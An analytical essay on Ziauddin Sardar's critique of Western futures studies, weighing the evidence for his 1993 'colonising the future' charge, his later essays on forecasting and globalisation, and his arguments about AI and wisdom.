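# Ziauddin Sardar's "Colonising the Future" and His Critique of Western Futures Studies

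## Who Sardar is and what futures studies was when he criticised it

Ziauddin Sardar is a British-Pakistani writer who has worked since the 1970s in futures studies, the study of what may happen and what people would like to happen. In 1993 he argued that the field was becoming a way for the West to decide everyone else's future. He wrote that an elite of white, mostly American men was becoming its recognised authorities, and that the more the field settled around these men, the less room it would have for other cultures.

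Sardar used "colonising the future" as a metaphor for the way one culture's picture of the future, along with the experts and textbooks that spread it, crowds out the pictures other cultures might form. He did not conclude that people should stop studying the future. The publisher of *An Introduction to Futures Studies*, which Sardar (2026) wrote for newcomers, describes the field as both "a tool for empowerment" and "an instrument of colonisation".

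### Sardar's work

Sardar came to futures studies through Islam. In *The Future of Muslim Civilisation* (1979), he described a thriving future Muslim civilisation. In an interview with the website Five Books, he said the book came from a puzzle. Devout Muslims are always preparing for a future life, both in the hereafter and on earth, which they hold in trust for later generations, yet he found the future missing from contemporary Muslim thought. In *Islamic Futures* (1985), he criticised ideas then dominant among Muslim thinkers, such as the "Islamic state" and "Islamic economics". According to the reading list in Postnormal Times' *Futures Studies*, he argued there that Muslims could shape desirable futures if they rethought pious orthodoxy.

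By 1993, Sardar had been publishing in English on non-Western futures for fourteen years. His complaint that the field's reference works ignored such writing was partly about the treatment of work like his own. He therefore had inside knowledge of the problem, but also a personal stake in the criticism.

Sardar later edited *Futures*, one of the field's main journals, from 1999 to 2013, according to *Ziauddin Sardar*, the profile of him kept by the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies (CPPFS). The journal dates from 1968, and Kristóf (2024), in *Development tendencies and turning points of futures studies*, ranks it as one of the two that have consistently been the most influential in the field. Sardar became its editor six years after he attacked futures studies in its pages, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the field shut its critics out altogether. However, his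 appointment is weak evidence about whom students were reading in 1993.

Sardar now directs the Centre for Postnormal Policy and Futures Studies. The International Institute of Islamic Thought describes it as a network of scholars who promote "futures literacy" with a focus on marginalised people. "Postnormal" refers to Sardar's later idea that the world has entered a period in which old assumptions fail and new ones have yet to form. He has worked as a science journalist for *Nature* and *New Scientist*, held a chair in postcolonial studies at City University, London, and published more than sixty books.

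Futurists regard Sardar highly. Contributors to *Celebrating a Life Beyond "Normal"* (Jones, 2025), a volume edited for his seventieth birthday, include Jim Dator, who founded the Hawaii Research Center for Futures Studies, and the philosopher of science Jerry Ravetz. But much of the writing about Sardar comes from friends and colleagues, so its praise should be discounted somewhat. Serra del Pino (2022), for example, writes in *Postnormal Despite Himself* as a member of the same centre as Sardar and as his "adoptive brother".

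### What futures studies is

Sohail Inayatullah's *Futures Studies* (2013) defines the field as the systematic study of possible, probable and preferable futures, and of the worldviews and myths that underlie each. In his account, futurists moved over about fifty years from predicting the future to mapping alternative futures, and then to shaping the ones people want. Inayatullah himself replied to Sardar's paper in 1993 and later co-edited a collection of Sardar's writings.

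Prediction is one of several steps in futures studies. A forecaster might estimate Karachi's population in 2050, perhaps with a margin of error, but a futures researcher would also ask what different cities Karachi could become, what each outcome depends on, and which of them its residents would choose.

People who used older names for the field, such as "futurology", hoped for a discipline with mathematical tools that could predict accurately, as the SF Encyclopedia's *Futures Studies* explains. Frequent failures weakened that hope, as did complexity theory, which showed that in some systems a small disturbance can have large and unpredictable effects. The plural "futures" reflects this change. The World Futures Studies Federation's *About Futures Studies* uses the plural to counter the idea that there is only one future, which it considers both politically loaded and conceptually limited.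 Sardar (2010), in *The Namesake*, similarly argued that "futures studies" serves plurality and diversity better than "futurology" or "foresight", and added that the work yields its benefits largely in the present.

American futures studies grew out of the military. After the Second World War, General Henry Arnold set up a research centre on future warfare, which became the independent RAND Corporation in 1948. Planners there needed ways to think about weapons and wars with no precedent, and Herman Kahn, a RAND strategist, wrote scenarios of how a nuclear conflict might go. France had a different tradition. Bertrand de Jouvenel insisted that nobody can know the future, only conjecture about it, and that studying it is therefore an art. Europeans had raised doubts about prediction a generation before Sardar wrote. Sardar went further and asked whose futures the field was studying.

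How far futures studies had developed by 1993 depends on the standard used. Kristóf dates its recognition as an academic discipline to the 1960s, and cites a course that the writer Alvin Toffler taught at the New School for Social Research in 1966 and a doctoral programme at the University of Massachusetts in 1969. Sardar (1993), in *Colonising the future*, applied a stricter standard. He wrote that the field had its methods, journals and classics, but that most universities did not offer it as they offered physics or economics. He thought it "simply a matter of time" before they did. His paper therefore warned about textbooks and curricula that people were still writing and could still change.

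### The methods

In 1993, Sardar dismissed several techniques, including technological forecasting, computer simulation and the Delphi method, as "paraphernalia". He did not list scenarios, but they belong with these techniques.

Trend extrapolation is the most common method, and much technological forecasting relies on it. Researchers collect figures on something like population or computing power and project the trend forward. The SF Encyclopedia warns that precise-looking numbers can distract people from whatever might slow or reverse the trend.

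The Delphi method, another RAND invention, pools expert judgement. Organisers ask each expert for a numerical answer and the reasons for it, circulate the results to the group, and ask everyone to reconsider. The experts stay anonymous throughout so rank and force of personality cannot sway the outcome.

In computer modelling, researchers specify how quantities affect one another and use a computer to calculate how they will change over time. The best-known example is *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report to the Club of Rome, an association concerned with global problems. Its modellers simulated how population, resource use and pollution would interact if existing trends continued. They treated the world as a single unit, but a second model for the Club, in 1974, divided it into ten regions.

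Scenarios are plausible stories about how events might combine, not predictions. A common method is to take two important uncertainties, give each two possible outcomes, and describe the four futures that result. In practice, many scenario writers in business and government choose one "most likely" future and vary it slightly.

People make cultural choices before they apply these procedures, when they decide which trends matter or who counts as an expert. The procedures themselves are not inherently Western. Anonymity in a Delphi exercise protects a junior panellist from a senior one, but it doesn't help people the organisers never invited. In 1993, Sardar objected mainly to the purpose the techniques served, which he took to be preserving Western control.

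The Dutch sociologist Fred Polak argued in *The Image of the Future*, first published in 1955, that positive images of what is possible come before or alongside every great period of social change. His evidence was a correlation in the history of Western civilisation, which cannot show whether the images influenced the changes or the reverse. But if he was even partly right, a society that takes its image of the future from elsewhere has given up some of its power to direct itself.

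### Two organisations with similar names

The World Future Society is an American organisation whose founder, Edward Cornish, was a journalist in Washington. The Cold War had left him with what he called an obsession with whether there was "any way to decide what may happen in the future". According to AAI Foresight's *Edward S. Cornish (1927-2019)*, an obituary with tributes from colleagues, he posted a six-page newsletter, *The Futurist*, to people he thought might be interested, and founded the society on 18 October 1966. Anyone could join, and it had about 3,000 members by 1967 and later about 30,000, by one colleague's estimate. Cornish had come to see the future as an "exciting frontier". Sardar would later use a similar image against the field when he called the non-Western future its "last frontier".

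The World Futures Studies Federation is a smaller, more academic and more international body. Its founders first met in Oslo in 1967 and established it in Paris in 1973. The Federation says it arose from European criticism that the American approach was too empirical, meaning too attached to trends and prediction. Some of its members then tried to bring non-Western cultures into the field. The Federation treats that effort as a separate tradition, one of five that the futures scholar Jennifer Gidley identifies.

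This matters for judging Sardar because much of his 1993 evidence comes from publications that the World Future Society issued or sponsored. Others support his view of the society itself. In *Asleep at the wheel*, Richard Slaughter (2008) looked back on about a dozen of its conferences and called the "world" in its name an "idealistic fiction". He wrote that, apart from one members' meeting in Salzburg and a couple of gatherings in Toronto, it had put nothing into events abroad in forty years. Slaughter had a grievance, since the organisers of one meeting had dropped his agenda item without discussion. But Jerome Glenn, who admired Cornish, also conceded in his tribute that the members were mostly American. The society did have chapters in Mexico and China, so not all its members were American. Evidence about the society cannot settle whether Sardar is right about futures studies as a whole,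 including the Federation.

### Orientalism and the disciplines before futures studies

Sardar wrote that Orientalism had colonised the history of non-Western cultures, anthropology had colonised the cultures themselves, and development had colonised the present of the Third World. He argued that futures studies was now becoming the tool for colonising the future, which was all that remained.

The series starts from *Orientalism* (1978) by the Palestinian-American literary scholar Edward Said. "Orientalism" had been the ordinary name for the Western study of Asia and the Middle East. Said argued that its scholars, along with novelists and colonial officials, had invented "the Orient" as a single place, unchanging and irrational, against which Europe could define itself as modern and reasonable. Each writer relied on earlier ones, so the picture gained authority with little input from the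 people it described, and that authority made colonial rule look natural. Sardar drew most directly on the point about writers relying on one another, and in 1993 he looked for the same habit in the bibliographies and teaching guides of futures studies. According to Malik (2022), in *Ziauddin Sardar*, his wider work also traced the orientalist picture back to medieval times, well before European colonialism, and forward into newspapers and television.

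For anthropology, Sardar cited, among others, *Anthropology and the Colonial Encounter* (1973), a collection edited by the anthropologist Talal Asad. Asad argued that European anthropologists could study colonised peoples because European governments ruled them, and that this inequality shaped what the anthropologists asked and how they wrote. Asad was more careful than Sardar's one-line summary suggests, and thought it a mistake to see anthropology as mainly an aid to colonial administration. For development, Sardar gave no reference in his closing series, but he described how Western scholars became the authorities on poor countries by citing one another, how their textbooks became standard in those countries, and how they then went there as consultants and wrote the national plans.

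Alena Kulinich of Seoul National University calls the conclusion Sardar drew from this series an "ominous prediction". He took a pattern from three earlier disciplines and extended it to a fourth, futures studies. His argument therefore depends on whether the pattern holds and how closely futures studies resembles the earlier disciplines. Scholars dispute the pattern. The historian Bernard Lewis objected in 1982 that Said had passed over the Germans, who were leading orientalists even though Germany had no empire in the Middle East. The resemblance is also imperfect. Said complained that Western scholars wrote about the East constantly and got it wrong, whereas much of Sardar's evidence is that futurists hardly mentioned the non-West. Being left out may do as much harm as being misdescribed, but Sardar has to show that separately.

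### The texts

The main statements of his case, in order:

- 1993: "Colonising the Future: The 'Other' Dimension of Futures Studies", the paper in *Futures* that makes the original charge.
- 1999: Sardar's *Rescuing All Our Futures*, a collection he edited, with essays by Inayatullah, Slaughter and the Indian social critic Ashis Nandy among others. The Postnormal Times reading list misdates it to 1993.
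- 2003: Sardar's *Islam, Postmodernism and Other Futures*, a Reader that Inayatullah and Gail Boxwell edited. A summary on Metafuture, Inayatullah and Ivana Milojević's website, shows a section on the Western colonisation of futures studies.
- 2010: "Welcome to Postnormal Times", which Sardar, in *Welcome to postnormal times*, developed from a lecture of October 2009. Serra del Pino considers it his most influential piece.
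- 2026: *An Introduction to Futures Studies*, and a companion volume on Muslim thinking about the future by Sardar and Sarajkić (2026), in *An Introduction to Islamic Futures*.

Sardar (1993), *Colonising the Future*, almost certainly appeared in *Futures* 25(2), although Sardar's website and an Arabic translation of the paper both list the issue as 25(3). The replies ran in the same issue as the paper, and one of them, Inayatullah (1993), *Colluding and colliding with the orientalists*, is in 25(2), on pages 190 to 195.

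## The 1993 argument that the future was being colonised

Sardar opened his paper with a history of futures studies and a diagnosis of two bad habits among futurists. The history is sweeping, and some of its dates are wrong. He then turned to libraries and classrooms, asking whom the field cites, indexes and teaches. Most of his evidence is in this later part.

### Three phases of futures studies

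Sardar borrowed his periods from the futures scholars Eleonora Masini and Katrin Gillwald, whose 1990 article distinguished three approaches. Until the 1960s, analysts worked mainly on military problems. In the 1960s and early 1970s, individual writers such as Toffler, de Jouvenel and Robert Jungk became influential. After that, organisations commissioned futures work and tied it to their own decisions and goals, an approach Masini and Gillwald expected to dominate. Sardar kept the periods but argued that they look distinct only from a Western perspective. He wrote that futurists in each period had used non-Western societies to define their own field.

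Sardar's case is clearest for the military period. The United States had just become a superpower and wanted to know which newly independent countries might turn to socialism. Analysts looked for likely trouble spots and drew up development programmes to keep those countries on the Western side.

Sardar has less evidence for the second period. He starts it with Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which he dates to 1965 (it came out in 1962), followed by the environmental movement, the Berkeley protests and the counterculture. These were mostly Western people's arguments with their own societies. The non-West appears as a source of spiritual ideas, which Sardar treats separately, and then as a threat. Arab oil producers asserted themselves through the OPEC cartel, Iran had an anti-Western revolution, and alarmed governments and companies began to pay for futures research. He argues that this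 did much to make the field serious.

One of his examples is the Office of Technology Assessment, which he calls a "national energy department". It was an agency of Congress, and the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* describes its job as giving legislators early indications of the good and bad effects of technology. Congress created it through *The Technology Assessment Act of 1972*, dated 13 October of that year, a year before the Arab oil embargo. A House committee had begun serious work on the idea in 1965, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Document of the Day* (2009). *The Limits to Growth* also appeared in 1972, as Sardar's own notes record, so neither the book nor the Office can have been a response to the oil shock.

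Sardar did call the shock a "contributory factor" rather than the sole cause, and he mentioned that environmental groups had lobbied for the Office. Some of his other examples fit better. The Club of Rome's second report came out in 1974, and Western leaders held their first economic summit in 1975. The shock probably brought the field money and attention. But worry about growth and pollution was older and came from inside the West, which makes it hard to accept that futurists defined themselves against the non-West in every period.

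Sardar thought that futurists in the 1980s were using their techniques to preserve Western control. He names *The Futurist* and one popular book, Cetron and O'Toole's *Encounters with the Future* (1982), as examples, but doesn't analyse either.

### The Columbus affliction and the More syndrome

Sardar used the term "Columbus affliction" for futurists who treat the future as Columbus treated the Americas, as new territory that will relieve a crisis at home. He had in mind technological optimists like Kahn and American consultants who sell forecasts to companies. They see the future as a market to enter and a product to sell.

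Sardar named the "More syndrome" after Thomas More, who drew on Amerigo Vespucci's descriptions of the New World when he wrote *Utopia* in 1516. As Sardar reads him, More took a place where real people lived by their own ideas and replaced those ideas with European ones, to rescue European humanism. Sardar thought that many gentler, more spiritual futurists were doing the same with Asia. They picked out whatever suited a secular outlook, such as Zen Buddhism, ignored the rest, and presented the result to the countries it came from. He was scathing about E. F. Schumacher, the economist who promoted "Buddhist economics", and wrote that countries with a long Buddhist tradition had much greater minds to draw on.

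The example Sardar examines is the physicist Fritjof Capra. In *The Turning Point* (1982), Capra argued that modern physics and Indian metaphysics describe reality in similar ways, drawing on the Buddhist philosopher Nagarjuna and the twentieth-century mystic Aurobindo. Sardar took his criticism of Capra from an essay by the Indian writer Claude Alvares in *The Revenge of Athena* (1988), a book Sardar edited.

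Capra had compared mystical intuition to the four-dimensional space-time of Einstein's physics. Alvares asked how Capra could know that a mystic's experience stops at four dimensions, since a dimension is a tool of analysis and means nothing to mystics. The comparison also ties Indian metaphysics to current physics, so the metaphysics will look antiquated when physicists change their minds, even though it hasn't changed.

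Capra also wanted scientists to give up reductionism, which explains things by their smallest parts, for a systems approach that looks at how the parts work together. He thought this was close to Eastern views of nature. Alvares replied that both approaches are products of the analysing mind, which mystics distrust, so equating mysticism with systems thinking turns mysticism into one more scientific method. He called this "science in a fresh phase of colonisation", in which scientists who reach a dead end search other traditions and absorb what they find.

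The point about physics is good and holds whether or not Indian metaphysics is true. The point about the mind is much weaker because it oversimplifies Indian thought, which is what Alvares objected to in Capra. Alvares wrote that non-Western cultures rank the mind second as a way of knowing, but India's Nyaya school made logic and valid inference its main subject, and Nagarjuna himself is famous for his arguments.

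The two labels also create a problem when used together, because a futurist who ignores non-Western thought has the Columbus affliction and one who uses it risks the More syndrome. Sardar's complaints suggest that he would accept, roughly, a futurist who credits the tradition, reads its own thinkers and does not strip out the religion. But he never states this standard in the paper.

### How a discipline gets its authorities

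Sardar drew on information science to explain how scholars gain authority. Two works are "co-cited" when a later paper cites both. If many papers cite both Herman Kahn and the sociologist Daniel Bell, an analyst will infer that their work belongs to the same subject and is important to it. The analyst can outline a field by mapping many such pairs.

Sardar argues that newcomers then follow the map. Scholars in a small network cite one another and control a journal or two. Editors of abstract journals, which summarise new publications, decide what else researchers will see. Textbook writers rely on what is easy to find, and poorer countries then import the books and the experts, as Sardar said they had done in development studies. This process can exclude people without anyone intending it, and he described much of what he found as unwitting.

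He didn't measure any of this. He mentioned that online citation indexes made such counts quick, but he reported none for futures studies. Five years later, the field still hadn't settled around a single set of authorities. In *Pedagogy, Culture and Futures Studies* (1998), Inayatullah described it as still contentious, with no dominant paradigm.

### What Sardar found in the reference works

Sardar went through a handful of reference works and teaching guides, looking for non-Western names. He began with *Future Survey*, a monthly journal of abstracts that Michael Marien edited for the World Future Society. For the 1992 annual volume, Marien drew on more than 150 book publishers and more than 250 journals. He covered only English-language material and acknowledged that most of it was by Americans and about American concerns. Sardar answered that a "vast reservoir" of non-Western work existed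 in English, so the language rule could not explain its absence. This is one of his better points. But he also said that non-Western contributions were "totally absent" from the journal, without giving figures.

The lack of non-Western writers in *Unesco Future Scan* was harder to excuse, because a United Nations agency had designed it for readers everywhere. Its first issue, in June 1992, contained four bibliographies, on world futures, the environment, peace and culture, and regions and countries. Sardar found only one entry by a non-Western writer across the four, and it was on Thailand. A separate bibliography on futures education had one more, from India.

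He then turned to textbooks. Cornish (1977), in *The study of the future*, presented eleven leading futurists: ten white men and one white woman, the anthropologist Margaret Mead. The book's annotated bibliography of 119 items included a couple of women and, by Sardar's count, no non-Western writers. Sardar expected books like this to become standard in the Third World. The library of Malaysia's economy ministry holds a copy, though this does not show that anyone taught from it.

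Two newer teaching guides, both from 1991, did no better, since neither cited a non-Western writer. David Hicks wrote one in London for a project on "global futures", and Richard Slaughter wrote the other in Melbourne. Sardar thought Slaughter's was much the better of the two, but he objected to a passage on "wisdom culture", which listed ideals such as balancing reason with intuition and seeing all religions as one in spirit. Sardar said that Slaughter had borrowed these ideals from non-Western cultures without acknowledgement, though Sardar didn't name the cultures. He added that Slaughter could have seen a living wisdom culture, that of Aboriginal Australians, from his office window.

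Sardar's harshest comments were about *What Futurists Believe* (1989), by Joseph Coates and Jennifer Jarratt. They had recruited ten business subscribers, shown them a list of 125 futurists, and ended up with 17 white men, mostly American, whose average age was 58. They left out non-Western futurists because American futurists knew them less well, and said they could find no American woman of equal stature. The book includes a diagram of each man's influences, and none of the diagrams shows a non-Western source. Coates and Jarratt themselves listed women, minorities and religion among the subjects their futurists had generally ignored.

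Their main criterion was that a futurist should have something to say that was relevant to corporations, so the book is poor evidence of whom the field as a whole respected. But they left out non-Western futurists for a reason close to the mechanism Sardar described. People who were not already known to the network stayed out of the book that would have made them known.

Comparing the two lists of leading futurists, which Sardar didn't do, gives a rough check on the idea that a fixed circle of authorities ran the field. Only Bell and Arthur C. Clarke appear on both, a small overlap even though four of Cornish's eleven had died by 1989. The kind of person listed stayed much the same despite the turnover in names over twelve years. However, one of the 17 was Marien, whose journal influenced which futurists other people read about.

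### The four claims inside "colonising"

Sardar used "colonising" to mean at least four things: leaving out non-Western authors, taking non-Western ideas, exporting Western agendas, and stopping people from imagining other futures. His survey supports some of these claims much better than others.

This evidence best supports the claim that non-Western authors were excluded. Someone who learned the field from these works in 1993 would have met almost no non-Western writers. It is uncertain how far this applies to the rest of the field, because Sardar chose the works himself and never counted the non-Western literature that their compilers could have used. One non-Western entry in four bibliographies may be close to proportionate if 2 per cent of eligible writing was non-Western, but would be a glaring omission if the figure was 30 per cent.

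Some of that literature certainly existed. The World Futures Studies Federation met in Beijing in September 1988, and *The Futures of Development* (Masini, Dator and Rodgers, 1991) published a selection of the papers, including one by the Indian writer J. C. Kapur on "emerging new nations". UNESCO itself launched a project on the futures of cultures in 1990, according to the preface to *The futures of cultures* (1994). This strengthens the complaint about *Future Scan*, since UNESCO's bibliographers were overlooking the kind of work that UNESCO was sponsoring. It also counts against Sardar's suggestion that futures studies looked like a purely American concern with some European support, because parts of the field were already more international than its bibliographies.

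A count of citations can't show that anyone took ideas from another culture. Sardar based that claim on his readings of Capra, Schumacher and Slaughter. A detailed argument supports the Capra example, but Sardar would have needed to identify a source to support the Slaughter one.

Sardar's claim about the export of agendas was mostly a prediction. He wrote that it was "only a matter of time" before the experts in these books arrived in the Third World to set up departments and write plans. His only evidence that this had already begun was a single sentence about three national plans.

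The loss of imagined alternatives is the most serious charge, but the survey offers the least evidence on it. Later writers have called such losses "stolen futures", a phrase that *The Future as a Public Good* takes from the literature on decolonisation. To show this loss, Sardar would have needed evidence about what people in Karachi or Lagos imagined before and after they encountered Western futures work. His "vast reservoir" of non-Western writing even suggests the opposite. If so many people were writing about their own futures, American editors had not stopped them from imagining those futures, although they may have kept them from finding readers.

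### Malaysia's Vision 2020 and the Global 2000 report

Sardar wrote that the American *Global 2000* report, rather than local people, had set the priorities of Malaysia's Vision 2020, China 2000 and Mexico 2000. This claim can be checked, but his only reference was to *Global 2000* itself.

President Carter ordered the *Global 2000* study in 1977, and his government released it in July 1980. Federal agencies projected population, resources and the environment to 2000, assuming that policies would not change, and foresaw a more crowded and polluted world. Carter had not asked for policy advice, and a reviewer in Resources' *Entering the Twenty-First Century* found no explicit recommendations in the report but thought its presentation implied many. Carter's team delivered separate recommendations in January 1981. If *Global 2000* itself influenced other countries' plans, it probably did so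 by suggesting which problems mattered.

Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, had other priorities when he launched Vision 2020 in a speech to business leaders on 28 February 1991. In *Malaysia*, Mahathir (1991) called for a fully developed country by 2020, "in our own mould" and not a copy of Britain or Japan. He set out nine challenges, and expected the most basic to be uniting the country's ethnic groups into one nation. The others included a democracy suited to Malaysia, strong religious values and a fair distribution of wealth. He planned to use exports, privatisation and rapid industrialisation to grow the economy by about 7 per cent a year for thirty years, which would make it roughly eight times larger.

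Nakamura's *ビジョン 2020 の骨子と背景* ("The outline and background of Vision 2020") reproduces the full text in Japanese translation. The text has one paragraph on protecting land, air, water and forests, and never mentions *Global 2000*. Mahathir was impatient with foreign environmentalists. The Los Angeles Times (1991) quoted him telling the same business council that people blamed tropical logging for the thinning ozone layer and ignored the fuels and chemicals of the rich countries.

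Nakamura explains the speech mainly by Malaysian politics. After ethnic riots in 1969, the government had adopted a twenty-year policy of reducing poverty and narrowing the gap between Malays and other groups. By the late 1980s, a recession, renewed ethnic tension and a split in the ruling party had strained that policy, and Vision 2020 let Mahathir put growth ahead of redistribution when he needed to. Lim (1991), then the opposition leader and hardly neutral, also saw a domestic motive. In *Mahathir's Vision 2020 is his attempt to win the support*, he told his party that Mahathir was courting the 48 per cent of voters who had just rejected the ruling coalition. ISIS Malaysia (2009), a think tank in Kuala Lumpur, says that it helped to craft the plan.

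Vision 2020 may still have drawn on Western ideas. Nakamura mentions Thatcherism as a possible source of the privatisation policy, and notes that a United Nations agency had proposed looser rules on foreign investment in 1985. Mahathir also told his audience that land had once been the basis of wealth, that a "second wave" of industry had followed, and that knowledge was now taking over. This is very close to Toffler's scheme in *The Third Wave* (1980), though Mahathir didn't name him. Toffler was one of Cornish's eleven, so Sardar may have been right that an American futurist had influenced the plan, even though he identified the wrong book.

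Sardar was also partly right that local people had not set the priorities, since Malaysia's prime minister announced them to business leaders. But this is a criticism of Malaysia's elite, and it doesn't show that the agenda was American.

The link to *Global 2000* may be stronger for other countries. Gerald Barney, who directed the research for the report, later founded the Institute for 21st Century Studies. According to the biographical notes in *Managing A Nation*, by Barney, Garrett and Kreutzer, his colleague Martha Garrett trained national teams at the institute to do their own long-range studies. The institute and UNESCO jointly published *Studies for the 21st century* (1991). The American report may plausibly have influenced other countries' plans through the institute, but Sardar doesn't mention this, and showing that it happened in China and Mexico would require evidence about those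 countries' studies.

### From Orientalism to futures studies

Sardar went straight from the national plans to his closing sequence, in which futures studies follows Orientalism, anthropology and development as an instrument of colonisation. Of the three precedents, he discussed only development in detail in the paper, giving Orientalism and anthropology little more than a sentence and an endnote each.

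He was also inconsistent about how far the colonisation had gone. Midway through the paper, he declared the future "well and truly colonized". At the end, he wrote that the three older disciplines had "colonized" their territories, but that futures studies "is becoming" the tool for colonising the future. The later wording fits his evidence better, because in 1993 the university departments and foreign consultants he feared were still mostly a forecast. Sardar ends the paper without saying how anyone might change course.

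## Forecasting, globalisation and AI as a single path to the future

In 1993, Sardar asked whom futurists read and cite. In "The Problem of Futures Studies", published in the Indian journal *Seminar* in December 1997, he asked how people in general had come to picture the future. He looked for answers in car advertisements, airport business books and satellite television, as well as in the field's reference works. He then made the essay the first chapter of *Rescuing All Our Futures*.

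The charge is more serious when applied to a picture of the future than to a bibliography. Once most of the world has absorbed that picture from television and advertising, nobody can correct it the way an editor corrects a bibliography, by adding the missing names.

Sardar's judgement also became harsher. He ended the 1993 paper by saying that futures studies was "becoming" the tool for colonising the future, but he opens the new essay by calling the future "already an occupied territory". Yet his website introduces the book by calling the future the last frontier where non-Western societies "are still free". The two statements are hard to reconcile unless "colonised" means that one picture of the future dominates but people can still form others. He probably meant this, since he ends the essay by urging Asian societies to form their own.

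The book has eighteen chapters after Sardar's introduction. Masini, whose three periods Sardar had borrowed in 1993, and Slaughter, whose teaching guide he had criticised, each wrote one. Ivana Milojević wrote about feminising futures studies and Susantha Goonatilake about de-westernising it. Others wrote about science, art, prophecy and dissent. Merryl Wyn Davies wrote the closing chapter, a bibliographic essay on "other futures studies", which was the kind of guide Sardar had looked for but not found.

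### Forecasting and the straight line

Sardar blamed three things for the colonised future: forecasting, globalisation, and the way futures studies was turning into a discipline.

Sardar argued that forecasters, however refined their techniques, extend a "selected" past and an "often privileged" present in a straight line. They have to choose which records to extend, and they tend to treat the circumstances of comfortable people as the norm from which everyone else's future will follow.

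Suppose a city has 100,000 cars and the number grows by 3.5 per cent a year, reaching about 200,000 in twenty years. If the city council accepts that figure as a fact about the future, it only has to decide where to put the roads. Proposals for more buses, homes nearer to work or charges for drivers drop out of the debate because they would change the number the council has agreed to plan for. The council builds the roads, driving becomes easier, and the number of cars reaches 200,000. The forecast proves accurate, but the council never considers the views of residents without cars, who may have been the majority.

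The harm in this example comes from treating the result as settled, not from the arithmetic, and Sardar did not separate the two. A projection can open debate as well as close it. *The Limits to Growth* also extended existing trends, but to persuade people to change course.

Sardar gave a real example in another essay, which Inayatullah and Boxwell included in their 2003 Reader. The historian Paul Kennedy had projected a population of between 10 and 14.5 billion in the second half of the twenty-first century, and expected the poor of the Third World to migrate in huge numbers to North America and western Europe. Sardar saw in this an old Western fear of "being swamped by non-whites". Such a forecast presents the people of poor countries mainly as pressure on other countries' borders, and includes little about what they might plan for themselves.

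Some Western forecasters accept part of the criticism. *What we got wrong*, from the European Union Institute for Security Studies, lists linear thinking and a bias towards the status quo among forecasters' errors. Its examples include the expectation that China would eventually become democratic and the EU's own 2012 report on global trends to 2030, which predicted a world more favourable to democracy and fundamental rights. In both cases forecasters expected other countries to become more like their own, which is close to what Sardar meant by a privileged present. People can also come to treat a single scenario as the expected future. The American futurist Andy Hines recalls on his blog, AndyHinesight, that the optimistic "Long Boom" began as one of four scenarios in *Wired* magazine, and that people have forgotten the other three.

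### Globalisation and the discipline

Sardar thought that globalisation had the same result as westernisation. Companies could move to where labour was cheap and taxes were low, while their management stayed in the industrial countries. Consumption was replacing production at the centre of economic life. Liberal democracy was spreading from Eastern Europe to Africa, and he thought Western culture as a whole was spreading with it, helped by Hollywood, pop music and CNN. The result was "one vision of how life is to be lived", which destroyed non-Western options for the future along with local traditions.

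Globalisation supports Sardar's point about forecasting because it can make a forecast come true. A consultant who predicts that people in Jakarta will live like people in Chicago is more likely to be right once both watch the same programmes and want the same goods.

But Sardar conflated politics and culture. Indonesians forced President Suharto from office in May 1998, five months after the essay appeared, and later held free elections. It would be strange to call that the loss of an Indonesian future. Sardar acknowledged that people were contesting the spread of Western culture, but he gave no example of an option that had disappeared.

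Sardar mostly repeated his 1993 case about the discipline itself. His main new evidence was the two-volume *Encyclopedia of the Future* (1996). He found only one person from outside the West in its list of the hundred most influential futurists, and nothing on Malaysia despite that country's serious long-range planning. He also suggested that the field had narrowed because it began as a movement interested in alternatives and lost that interest as American and European corporations took it up.

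He then reprinted, with small changes, his 1993 warning that Western futures experts would soon arrive in the Third World. More than four years had passed, and he named no expert who had arrived.

### Technology as a fixed path

Most of the forecasts that worried Sardar were about technology. Advertisers told people that the future was a mobile phone network or a new Vauxhall. Western experts appeared between programmes on Asian satellite channels to explain what high technology would bring. Sardar took the underlying message to be that the West owned the technologies that would give other countries a future, and that this future would be a copy of the West's.

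His best example is about schools. Parents and governments outside the West wanted children to learn computing so that their countries would not fall behind again. But the programs and websites the children would use were overwhelmingly Western, so a sensible decision, made freely, helped to close off other futures. Sardar offered no figures for what was online, however, and his expectation that the internet would carry very little non-Western content has not held up, given how much people now publish in Chinese, Arabic and Hindi.

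He also described a loop in which technology creates side effects, people turn to more technology to deal with them, and the process starts to look like a force with its own direction. Technological determinists believe that technology follows a fixed path to which societies can only adapt. Sardar rejected that belief but thought the loop had still locked societies into one direction.

His later afterword to *The Postnormal Times Reader Volume 2* (edited by Sardar, Miah and Jordan, 2024) defines technological determinism more broadly, as the view that innovation must go ahead whatever its moral consequences and so become the main driver of social and political change. This adds a moral claim to a factual one, and a person can hold either without the other. Someone who thinks advanced AI is unavoidable may still deplore it, and some who want it may think it could be avoided.

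Sardar applied the idea to AI by quoting the economist Glen Weyl and the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who had called AI "an ideology, not a technology" because its promoters overlook human agency. He also quoted the philosopher Yuk Hui, who argues that technology carries a worldview, and wanted people to explore how non-European thought might change the way technology develops.

Sardar wrote in the 1997 essay that "we have reached a technological plateau" and that new technologies brought no greater material benefit to most of humanity. This claim has aged badly. He had credited technology with the eradication of smallpox only a page earlier, and by 2024 he and his co-author Shamim Miah were calling generative AI "game changing". But his argument doesn't depend on a plateau, because a technology can advance quickly and still leave most people with no say in where it goes.

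### AI and wisdom

Sardar's fullest discussion of AI is the journal article *The smog of ignorance* (Sardar, 2020). It begins with a scheme popular in management studies, in which people refine data into information, information into knowledge, and knowledge into wisdom. Russell Ackoff, who proposed the scheme in 1989, thought computers could manage every step except the last, because wisdom requires judgement. Sardar feared AI would take over every step. The "smog" in his title is the mixture of lies, prejudice and unexamined assumptions that AI systems take in along with their data.

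Sardar said that a growing literature recommended AI as the "repository of all wisdom", but he named nobody who did so. He next quoted the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who warned that automation might push human wisdom aside.

The argument depends on what wisdom is. J. D. Swartwood, whom Sardar cited, treats it as the same kind of achievement as expert decision-making in firefighting or military tactics. Sardar conceded that AI would suit the job perfectly if wisdom involved nothing more. But he thought wisdom also required virtues such as compassion, humility and patience, which are hard to teach a machine. He thought it required responsibility too and, following Vallor, argued that only humans can answer for a decision, even one made by an AI system. He also asked whose wisdom the machine would learn, since Aristotle's was practical, the Buddha taught through paradoxes and the poet Rumi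 taught through stories.

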